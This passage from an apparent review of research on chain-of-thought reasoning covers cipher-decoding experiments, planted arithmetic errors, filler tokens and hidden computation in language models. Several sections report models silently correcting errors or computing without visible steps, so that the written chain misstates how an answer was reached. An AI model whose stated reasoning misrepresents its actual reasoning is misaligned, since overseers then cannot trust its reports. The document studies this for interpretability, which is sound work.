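Prabhakar and colleagues emphasize that, for likely words, GPT-4 gave the right answer after more wrong chains at shift 13 than at shift 4. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the wrong chains at shift 13 may have fewer wrong letters, which would make them easier to correct. Moving a letter 13 places in the wrong direction still gives the right letter, but moving it 4 places in the wrong direction does not.

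The nonsense strings are a better test. If a chain for "levjspx" has one wrong letter, nothing in the resulting string shows which letter is wrong, and a bias towards likely text would make the answer less accurate. To fix the error, GPT-4 has to go back to the coded string. It fixed 19 of 84 such chains at shift 13 and 1 of 79 at shift 4. That gap is what one would expect if GPT-4 could decode shift 13 directly, without relying on the chain.

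"Memorization" may be a misleading name for that route, since GPT-4 can't have memorized whole nonsense strings. It must have decoded them again, in pieces, without writing the pieces down. It could have done this by recalling practiced letter pairs or through some hidden calculation that works best for a shift of 13.

*How to think step-by-step* (2024) found something similar inside another model, Meta's Llama 2. It examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Some heads collected the answer from the question, and others collected it from the steps the model had already written. The routes from the question became less common as the chain went on. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, likewise describes reasoning as a mixture of written steps and parallel shortcuts. But Llama 2's shortcuts could pick up a token that was already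 in the question. A cipher prompt doesn't contain the decoded word, so a shortcut there has to do some decoding.

### Six right letters out of seven

The two-path account can't explain why GPT-4 answered correctly after 34 of its 74 wrong chains for likely words at shift 4. By the paper's reasoning, GPT-4 has no direct route to the answer at that shift, so it must have got the answer from the chain, even though the chain was wrong.

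A chain that spells M, A, R, I, N, E, Q has one wrong letter, and an English reader can see that the word should be "mariner." Changing the Q to an R still uses the chain, because the other six letters identify the word.

Bayes' rule shows when such a correction is sensible. Take the chain S, T, A, Z again. Suppose each written letter is right 80 percent of the time, roughly the rate that the table implies, and that a wrong letter is equally likely to be any of the other 25. The two candidate words agree on the first three letters, so only the last one matters:

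P(chain | STAZ) / P(chain | STAY) = 0.80 / (0.20 / 25) = 100

The chain favours STAZ over STAY by 100 to 1. A decoder should still answer STAY if it expects that word more than 100 times as often as STAZ, which is very likely in ordinary English. If the letters were right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would be 2,475 to 1, so the decoder should be less ready to correct a more reliable chain.

Repairs of this kind could happen often enough to explain GPT-4's result at shift 4, where it gave the right answer after 46 percent of its wrong chains. If 26 percent of chains are right and errors are independent, about half of the wrong chains contain exactly one wrong letter, so a decoder that repaired only those would give the right answer after about half of its wrong chains. The errors may not be independent, so the match is only weak evidence, but GPT-4 wouldn't need any unusual ability to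 reach 46 percent.

Some chains cannot be repaired this way. McCoy and colleagues print one in which GPT-4 tries to decode "Dryco" at shift 10. The correct answer is "Those", but GPT-4's steps give A, I, M, W and E, so only the last letter is right.

People make similar corrections. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, in which participants who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle, treating it as a more plausible sentence with a small error.

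On this reading, GPT-4 gets some unlikely words wrong because it follows a policy that generally works well. The prompt gave no indication that many of the test words would be gibberish, and its solved example used the word "stay". Still, simply joining the letters in GPT-4's chain of thought would have gotten 21 percent of unlikely words right at shift 4, compared with 8 percent for GPT-4's own answers.

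Error correction doesn't explain everything either. It predicts the large gap between likely and unlikely words, but it can't account for the 19 repaired nonsense strings at shift 13 unless the model also used the input again. GPT-4 also gave wrong answers after 7 of its 26 correct chains for likely words at shift 4. Those chains already spelled common words, so there was no obvious reason to change them. Neither account predicts these failures, and some later reasoning models also give a wrong answer after a correct chain.

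The two accounts are compatible, and explaining GPT-4's behaviour probably takes both. It would help to know how many letters were wrong in each rescued chain. If most rescues fixed one or two letters, GPT-4 was using the chain, but if it often recovered from chains like the one for "Dryco", it was mostly getting the answer elsewhere.

### Errors planted in arithmetic

In the cipher experiment, GPT-4 made its own errors, so hard words could have caused both bad chains and bad answers. Planting an error in a correct chain avoids this problem. Yee, Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They took arithmetic word problems that a model had solved correctly, changed a number in its chain, deleted everything after the change and had the model continue.

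Yee and colleagues deleted the rest of the chain, so the models had no stated answer to copy. This matters because *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished chain mostly reads off the answer stated in the text, regardless of the steps before it.

GPT-4's success depended on how much evidence for the right number remained. Yee and colleagues tested three kinds of error, and the ranges cover four sets of problems:

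- When the planted error miscopied a number that had appeared earlier, GPT-4 reached the right answer in 95 to 99 percent of cases.
- When the error was in the result of a new calculation, it recovered in 74 to 79 percent.
- When the wrong result appeared twice, it recovered in only 26 to 54 percent.

A system that weighs the chain against other evidence should behave this way, because a repeated error looks more like a fact. In one printed example, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen's $100, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. The model then gave Daisy $173, which follows from the wrong number, but used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum. The correct total is $400, but the model answered $398, which follows from neither the question nor the altered chain alone.

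Signs of unreliability also made the models correct more. When Yee and colleagues scrambled ten characters in the text before the error, leaving the numbers alone, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70 to 99 percent. Larger errors had a similar effect, but the models differed in whether their text showed the repair:

| GSM8K problems | Size of error | Repair visible in the text | Silent repair |
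|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 7% | 72% |

A repair counts as visible here if the model commented on the error, redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after it. Yee and colleagues call these recoveries faithful and the silent ones unfaithful. They conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds, because each responded differently to the same changes. The evidence is mixed. Larger errors made visible repairs more common and silent ones rarer in GPT-4, but made both more common in Llama.

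Also, the models could already solve these problems and still had access to the question, so a model could recover by solving the problem again, much as GPT-4 may decode a rot-13 word a second time.

Even when a silent correction is sensible, it can give the reader a false account of where the answer came from. The cipher prompt makes silent corrections especially likely because its solved example goes straight from the last letter to the finished word, with no line for correcting a letter. GPT-4 could have added such a line, as it often did in arithmetic, but nothing in the format it was copying called for one.

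## Reasoning steps replaced by stars, dots or wrong letters

GPT-4's final word often differs from the one its chain spells, so the model may not need the letters in the chain. Researchers can test this by having a model write the same lines with a blank symbol in place of each letter. If the model does just as well, the letters weren't responsible for its accuracy, and the benefit may come from the extra computation that any longer text allows.

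### A fixed number of layers

The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer takes the numbers, called activations, that the layer below produced, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new activations up. A small experimental transformer may have 4 layers and a large one 94, but each model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

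Within one run, information can only move up through the layers, so if a model works out an intermediate result in layer 40, only the layers above 40 can use it, whether at that token or at later ones. A calculation with enough steps that each depend on the one before will therefore run out of layers.

A written token gets around this limit because the next run takes it in at the bottom layer and can use every layer to process it. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a long list of instructions rearranges them in sequence. To answer immediately, the model has to combine all the instructions within its fixed number of layers. With a chain of thought, it can write down the new order after each instruction, so each run has to apply only one.

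### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The table gives their results for an input of length n.

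| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | also any task that a finite-state machine can do |
| any power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state. The cups are an example, with their order as the state and each instruction as a symbol. The machine follows a rule δ:

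new state = δ(old state, next symbol)

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes each state as a token. In each run, it looks up the last state it wrote and the next input symbol, then applies δ once. Without a chain, it would have to do the equivalent of n such steps in a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely believe this is impossible for some machines, including the one for five cups, but no one has proved it.

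Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*: with T intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require many steps in a row, such as repeated squaring and combining rearrangements like those of the cups. A few layers were enough when the transformers used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed altogether.

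The theory has stayed broadly the same since. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain inside TC⁰, and says that a chain of unlimited length lets a transformer imitate any computer program.

These theorems concern what a transformer can do if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have suitable values. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may not learn to use the steps effectively. Their construction also relies on an idealized form of attention and a small change to the usual design. So the theorems give good reason to think a chain could carry a real multi-step computation, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4's chains do.

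A row of dots is much less powerful than a row of written results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel. But every dot is the same, so the text can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰.

Decoding a shift cipher doesn't require the extra depth. Each letter can be decoded independently, so a transformer could in principle decode all seven letters of a word in parallel. The theorems therefore don't explain why GPT-4 needed a chain of thought to decode words, and they leave open whether blank symbols would have been enough.

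### Stars in place of letters

In 2024, Prabhakar and colleagues used two prompts that replaced letters in the reasoning steps with stars. In the first, the solved example had lines such as "f -> *" and "g -> *", followed by the decoded word "stay". The second gave GPT-4 the example twice, first with the real letters and then with stars, and asked it to think about the correct letter behind each star without writing it down.

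Without any steps, GPT-4 had scored zero at most shifts, and it did about as badly with both of these prompts. Many of its answers were words connected with the topic of the prompt, such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram", much as it had produced famous quotations for sentences at rare shifts.

The starred chains had the same layout as the successful ones and gave GPT-4 at least as many runs as it had without steps, but neither was enough. GPT-4 lost only the letters themselves, so it must have been using them when it wrote the final word. This is good evidence that the written steps cause the gain in accuracy.

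Prabhakar and colleagues' further suggestion that the reasoning doesn't happen internally seems too strong, because GPT-4 has to find each letter internally before it can write it. When it writes stars instead, it may never work out the letters, or it may work them out in its upper layers, too late to use them in the final word. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

### Wrong letters in the solved example

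The researchers also corrupted the solved example in the prompt but still let GPT-4 write real letters in its own chain of thought. In one version, they replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones. In the other, they described the cipher as rot-13 but decoded the example with a shift of 14.

| Solved example | Coded text | Steps shown | Word shown | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
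| Correct | fgnl | s, t, a, y | stay | as usual with steps |
| Random letters | fgnl | w, a, b, i | stay | about the same |
| Shift of 14 | ghom | s, t, a, y | stay | about the same |
| Stars | fgnl | *, *, *, * | stay | as without steps |

GPT-4 needs the letters but can still answer correctly when they are wrong, because the stars and the random letters replaced different letters. The stars replaced the ones GPT-4 would have written for the new word, which left it nothing else from which to assemble its answer. The random letters appeared only in an example about a different word. GPT-4 had already learned the alphabet and something about shift ciphers in training, so it needed only the layout from the example, which was to take one letter per line and then write the word.

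GPT-4 evidently didn't imitate the errors in the example. If it had learned to write arbitrary letters, its reasoning steps would have been as useless as stars, and its accuracy should have dropped as far as it did with stars. With the shift of 14, it mostly followed the written description rather than the example that contradicted it.

Solved examples may still have to be valid in other tasks. The printed prompts all use shift 13, the shift most familiar to GPT-4, and "stay" is the correct decoding of "fgnl" even when the steps between them are random. If a cipher used an unfamiliar rule that the prompt didn't state, the example would be the only source of the rule, and errors in it would presumably reduce accuracy much more. Prabhakar and colleagues also describe the accuracy as approximately unchanged without giving scores, so it may have fallen slightly.

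### Dots and missing steps on ordinary questions

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tried blank symbols on ordinary questions. They gave a large Anthropic model eight multiple-choice tests, in subjects from school science to algebra, and replaced its chain of thought with groups of three periods. The replacements ranged from no periods to the length of the longest chain they had collected for the question. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any test and slightly lowered it on two.

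They also cut the model's chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, and writing it raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent. On two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts, the chain changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. The model already scored between 82 and 96 percent on those without a chain, so it had little need for one.

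A chain can also change answers without improving them much. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, ranked second to AQuA in how much answers depended on the chain, but the chain raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one point.

In a further test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and had it continue from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67 percent, although 7.2 was slightly closer. It had clearly used the altered number, even though the original was still in the question.

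Replacing a chain of thought with dots or cutting it short changes the text between the question and the answer, but not what the model has learned. A model might fail to use dots only because it was never trained to.

### Models that learn to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested that possibility by changing the training data. They trained small transformers, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits. The transformer has to say whether any three of them satisfy

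x + y + z = 0 (mod 10)

in every digit. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both columns, and 10 counts as 0.

On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the transformers were right every time when they had a row of dots before the answer. Without the dots they reached 66 percent, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. On lists of 6 strings, the dots made no difference because the transformers could solve the puzzle without them.

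The dots can help because 3SUM splits into many small tasks that don't depend on one another:

1. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of strings.
2. The next layer checks whether any third string cancels the sum.
3. At the answer, the transformer checks whether there was a match at any of the dots.

Pfau and colleagues found evidence that the dots contained such work. They froze a trained transformer except for its final attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, reaching 98 percent with 60 percent of them. This fits the procedure well, since the full row had about two dots per pair and each pair needs adding only once.

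The transformers learned to use the dots only when they also trained on written chains that listed the sums of the pairs. Half of their training examples had these chains, and the other half had dots. Transformers that trained on dots alone did no better than those without any. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human explanations. In eight of nine runs, training on these chains didn't help the transformers use dots.

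This may explain why the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler tokens, the dots and other empty symbols used in place of reasoning. Most worked solutions on the internet go step by step, so models learn little from them about working in parallel. The letters of a cipher can be decoded in parallel, and a transformer trained to work that way could probably decode one letter at each star. GPT-4's failure with stars therefore reflects what it had learned.

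### Filler tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

Later models can use filler without such training, though the gains in small open models were uneven. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the best filler for SmolLM was periods on one question set and line breaks on another, and that a large number of padding symbols badly hurt most of the models.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in three Chinese models. They put dots, or numbers or letters in order, between the question and the answer, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so they suppressed its usual chain of thought.

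| Task | Model | No filler | Best filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a series of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a series of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Solve a series of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

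One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

Brauer and colleagues examined the dots with the logit lens, a method that turns activations at a middle layer into the word the model would output from there. In DeepSeek V3, the two numbers to be added appeared at different dots, usually one near the start of the row and the other later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, it had still recalled the two numbers, but their sum did not appear.

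Finding a number in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and in 13 percent of cases it became the model's output. So the activations at the dots affect the answer, but the model also uses other information.

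The same method gave a different result when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a series of equations in which each value depends on the one before. With dots, the earlier values tended to appear in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers, as they did when the model answered at once. With a written chain, each value appeared right before the model wrote it. We would expect this from the argument about layers. Dots spread the computation over more positions, but it still goes through the layers only once, while writing a value lets the next step start again from the first layer. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

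Some models still gain little or nothing. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models ten solved examples and then had them answer with or without a count from 1 to 100 before the answer. These are five of them:

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | 4-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
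| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

GPT-5.5 hardly needed help with either task. The results for GLM-5 don't differ significantly from no effect at all.

A gain from filler also doesn't always indicate hidden reasoning. In a multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier text, including the question, and filler still helped Qwen3-235B. The benefit can't have come from computation on the question in those tokens. In another model, using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Brauer and colleagues' copying experiment is stronger evidence for hidden computation because it changes what the dots contain without changing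 their number or appearance.

Recent models can also combine several facts internally. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step ones. Brauer and colleagues report that adding counting tokens raised the three-step score from 18 percent to 34 percent.

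Extra tokens alone help some models as of 2026, although the evidence in 2023 suggested that they didn't. Written steps still help far more than filler does on the problems Baherwani and colleagues tested.

### Multiplication without written steps

Filler gives a trained model more room to compute. Researchers can also train a model so that it no longer needs the written steps. The University of Chicago describes a study in which Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues examined small transformers that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers.

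Long multiplication requires a model to keep intermediate results for later. Take 23 × 14:

- The ones column gives 3 × 4 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- The tens column gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1 again.
- The hundreds column gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The answer is 322. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns combine up to four products and a carry.

Transformers that Bai and colleagues trained directly on questions and answers got less than 1 percent right, whether they had 2 layers or 12. They also examined a transformer trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written steps in the training examples and gradually removes them. This transformer scored 100 percent without writing any steps.

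Bai and colleagues could read running sums like those in the columns above from the activations of the successful transformer, but not from those of the failed ones. The successful transformer computed products of digits in its early layers, stored them at particular positions, and retrieved them in later layers as needed. The researchers also trained a 2-layer transformer to predict the running sums internally as well as the final answer. It reached 99 percent accuracy, although a transformer of the same size had failed without this additional training signal.

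The failed transformers therefore had enough layers for the task but lacked suitable training. The written steps helped a transformer learn the procedure, which it could then carry out without them. So a model that writes no chain may still be doing a multi-step computation rather than completing a pattern.

In Baherwani and colleagues' test of four-digit multiplication, GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent right without a chain of thought or filler, and the open model Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3 percent. The university's claim that even the best systems fail at this task is out of date.

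### Training on the wrong traces

In 2025, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained a model on problems whose reasoning traces, another name for chains, were incorrect or irrelevant. According to Quanta Magazine, this didn't reduce the model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model the group trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution.

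This result is a more serious challenge to the idea that the computation happens in the chain than GPT-4's insensitivity to bad examples. GPT-4's prompt contained wrong letters, but the model still wrote its own, which were often useful. A model trained on irrelevant traces learns to write irrelevant traces, so the reasoning they appear to contain can't be what leads it to the right answer.

This could work in at least two ways. The model may solve the problem from the question alone and ignore the trace, in which case it should do equally well if it writes nothing. Or it may use the trace's tokens for extra computation, as Pfau and colleagues' transformers used dots, and should then do worse without them. Kambhampati suggests another possibility, that such tokens make the right answer easier to retrieve, whatever they mean.

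The result conflicts with a general claim that steps must be valid to be useful, but not with the results on starred ciphers, because GPT-4 had no special training in decoding words behind stars, while this model could adapt to its strange traces throughout training. The result also covers only one formal task, and a model may depend on valid steps in tasks where it has no other way to reach the answer.

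### Removing steps from a finished chain

Researchers can also delete parts of a reasoning model's written steps without changing the training or the prompt. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley did this kind of analysis on leading open reasoning models answering mathematics questions. Quanta Magazine reports that 30 to 60 percent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

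This supports Mitchell's remark that one can cut much of the text without harm. But a step can have little effect because it repeats another part of the chain. Suppose a chain for the cafeteria problem contains both "23 - 20 = 3" and "so there are 3 apples left". Deleting either line leaves the 3 in place, so each seems unnecessary when tested alone, but deleting both could change the answer. Such repetition is still a good reason not to treat every step as essential, and it would explain why a model can lose half of its chain and do almost as well.

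Deleting steps afterwards also can't show whether the model needed them to find the answer. A model may try one method, find that it fails, and then try another that works. Once the working method is in the text, the failed attempt has little effect on the final answer, even if it led the model to switch methods.

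## Reasoning models on ciphers, from o1 to 2026

GPT-4 wrote one line per letter because its prompt contained a solved example in that form. A reasoning model can write a much longer chain, check the result and start again. Its training might also have removed the bias towards likely text, since a plausible wrong word earns no reward when a program checks the answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, for this bias using tasks from their 2023 experiments.

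o1 decoded 92 percent of the sentences in the most likely group and 47 percent in the least likely. Even the lower score is close to what GPT-4, writing no steps, had managed on ordinary sentences. The bias was still there, though. It also appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words, and swapped articles with the words before them.

### Equal scores on rot-12 and rot-13

Familiarity with the cipher seemed to matter much less for o1 than for earlier models, which had done far better on rot-13 than on rot-12. o1 scored about the same on both when the answers were ordinary sentences. It also scored about the same on the common and rare versions of four other tasks, such as sorting words in alphabetical order (common) and reverse alphabetical order (rare).

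McCoy and colleagues were wary of this result because o1 did so well on both versions. When a test is too easy, all the scores are near the top and real differences disappear, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a model gets 0.01 percent of letters wrong in rot-13 and 0.05 percent in rot-12. It would decode about 99.5 and 97.5 percent of 50-letter sentences without error, and a test with a hundred sentences of each kind could easily miss the gap. If both error rates were ten times higher, their ratio would still be five to one, but the scores would be about 95 and 78 percent.

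The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. The sorting lists contained only words beginning with the letter *i*, so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. For the ciphers, they used less likely sentences. o1 still did as well on rot-12 as on rot-13 when the answer was very likely, but it did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 when the answer had a medium or low probability.

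So familiarity with the shift still mattered, but mostly when the problem was already hard for another reason. A model may be able to recover from a few mistakes if the decoded sentence is a likely one, whichever cipher it is decoding. This is harder with an unlikely sentence, so errors caused by an unfamiliar shift remain in the answer.

### Counting hidden tokens

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported how many tokens it contained. McCoy and colleagues used this number as another measure of difficulty. It can differ between two tasks even when o1 gets full marks on both.

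o1 got 100 percent of acronyms right when it had to join the first letters of words, and 99.9 percent when it had to join the second letters, but the second letters took far more tokens. Rot-12 also took far more tokens than rot-13, although accuracy was nearly identical. For the other three pairs of tasks, the two versions took almost the same number. Unlikely answers tended to take more tokens than likely ones in all four of the tasks that varied them.

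This is what we would expect if o1 made up for its lack of practice with rot-12 by working through more steps. It might recognize whole words in rot-13 but have to decode rot-12 letter by letter. A model that could only reproduce familiar decodings would fail at rot-12 instead of taking longer.

But a longer chain doesn't always mean the decoding was harder. o1 may have decoded a strange sentence correctly and then spent tokens checking it because it looked wrong. With rot-12, it may also have had to work out which way to move the letters, a choice that makes no difference at shift 13. The token count doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody outside OpenAI could read the chains.

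McCoy and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias towards likely text. Like other language models, o1 generates its chain and answer one token at a time, which may favour likely words. The bias could also arise when o1 compares several lines of reasoning, if it favours the one that leads to the most plausible answer. In GPT-4, the bias mostly affected the final word and had little effect on the letters in the chain. If o1 was similar, the bias mostly had its effect when the model produced its final answer.

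### Doubts about answers that aren't English

Some other reasoning models show their full chains, so researchers can look for this kind of second-guessing. Musawi and Lu (2025) found it in two of them in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They wanted a test that a model couldn't pass just by having seen the questions, and chose shift ciphers because anyone can make up new text to encode. They used 25 short English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 nonsense strings, such as "olksad twuqwej".

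Most of the results come from GPT-4o, a non-reasoning successor to GPT-4. When asked to decode a text with no limits on the format, it wrote out every letter, but when asked to encode a text, it gave only the answer. The table shows how often the whole text was right.

| GPT-4o | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding real words, with steps | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense, with steps | 28% | 40% | 32% |
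| Encoding real words, no steps | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense, no steps | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The results without steps look like GPT-4's from 2023, with some success at Caesar's shift of 3 and almost none at other shifts. Writing out the steps made the other shifts possible, even for nonsense text. The comparison isn't exact, because encoding and decoding are different tasks.

Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of real words at shift 3 to memorization, and suggest that GPT-4o had learned how particular English words look in that cipher. This is plausible for the answers GPT-4o gave without steps, but memorization explains less about decoding, where real words had a large advantage at every shift. A bias towards likely text would produce that advantage without any memorized pairs. GPT-4o did no better on nonsense strings at shift 3 than at the other shifts, but the three scores are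 only 7, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 25, so they can't show a trend in either direction.

One of GPT-4o's chains shows the bias. The coded text "udnler coptzh", at shift 3, decodes to "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o wrote all twelve letters correctly in its chain but then answered "ranker zlmqwe". It replaced the first string with an English word that starts with the same two letters, and correctly copied the second, which has no obvious similar English word. GPT-4 had also made this kind of error after correct chains.

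Correct steps were even less useful when Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table showing what each letter turns into, followed by the answer. The letters in its tables were always right, but only 2 percent of its answers were right at shift 9. The table doesn't list the letters in the order of the message, as a chain with one line per letter does, so GPT-4o still had to look up each letter and assemble the text without writing any intermediate steps.

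The researchers then tried QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It encoded 20 percent of the real phrases at shift 3 and 8 percent at shifts 6 and 9, compared with none for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. It encoded 4 percent of the nonsense at shift 3 and none at shifts 6 and 9, and decoded none of it at any shift. Their table has no scores for decoding real phrases.

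QwQ-32B often treated its decoded text as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and then ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The limit was 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model, and the researchers had also compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. Its scores of zero therefore show that a model can waste much of its chain reconsidering a correct result, but not that QwQ-32B couldn't decode nonsense.

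In February 2025, Musawi and Lu gave DeepSeek R1 the text that GPT-4o had decoded as "ranker zlmqwe". R1 wrote that its result "does not make sense in English" but kept it, and the result was correct. The long chain of thought seems to have stopped the bias toward sensible English from changing the answer, though this was a single trial.

R1 did worse when it had to encode "rakibo zlmqwe". It failed in all five attempts, even though its chains could contain the correct letters. The right answer is "udnler coptzh", and R1 gave these:

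- UDNLER COPTHZ
- udnler copszh
- UDNELR COPTZH
- udnler copthz
- udnelr coptzh

Four of the five answers contain the right letters with two neighbours swapped, and the other has one wrong letter. None is closer to English than the correct answer, so a bias towards likely words doesn't explain these errors. They look more like slips in copying. R1 may have had trouble combining single letters into the larger tokens that make up its answers, but five examples are too few to tell.

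### Finding the rule from three examples

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on longer texts. It used 262 pieces of invented private data, such as medical records and passport details, and encoded each with nine ciphers. The prompt included three examples of coded and decoded text and an instruction to think step by step, but the model had to work out the rule itself. An answer counted only if every character was right.

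The ciphers include rot-13 and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y. Others rearrange characters, for instance by swapping adjacent ones. In a second version of the test, the prompt also states the cipher's rule.

| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | All nine | All nine, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 26% | 7% | 6% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
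| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 59% | 26% | 58% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 46% | 68% | 20% | 35% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 60% | 79% | 41% | no score given |

Reasoning models mostly did better than other models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest average when the models had to find the rule. An early version of QwQ-32B scored less than 1 percent, so training a model to write long chains of thought did not guarantee success.

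GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, neither of them a reasoning model, did much better on rot-13 than on Atbash. GPT-4o scored almost four times as high, and Gemini scored 55 percent on rot-13 and less than 1 percent on Atbash. Both ciphers replace each letter with a fixed partner, so the gap is hard to explain except by greater exposure in training to rot-13, the best-known cipher on the internet. o1 and o1-mini did better on Atbash. Some of o1's low score on rot-13 came from answers that bore little resemblance to the correct text, perhaps because it had used the wrong rule, but o1-mini rarely failed in that way.

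Stating the rule more than doubled R1's average, raising it by 32 percentage points. On the cipher that swaps neighbouring characters, R1 went from less than 1 percent to 75 percent, so it could carry out the procedure but hadn't been able to work it out from three examples. R1 was the exception, since the reasoning model o1-mini gained 14 points, about the same as the 12 gained by GPT-4o, an ordinary model. These results make the contrast less clear than Li and colleagues suggest when they conclude that ordinary models rely on surface patterns while reasoning models gain from guidance.

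They also tested how much the models depended on likely text. They took the 40 texts that a small language model found most predictable and added noise, such as misspellings and odd punctuation. "Card Number", for example, became "Card Numbr". These are the scores on rot-13:

| Model | Original text | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.5% | 33.5% |
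| o1-mini | 55.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 5.5% |

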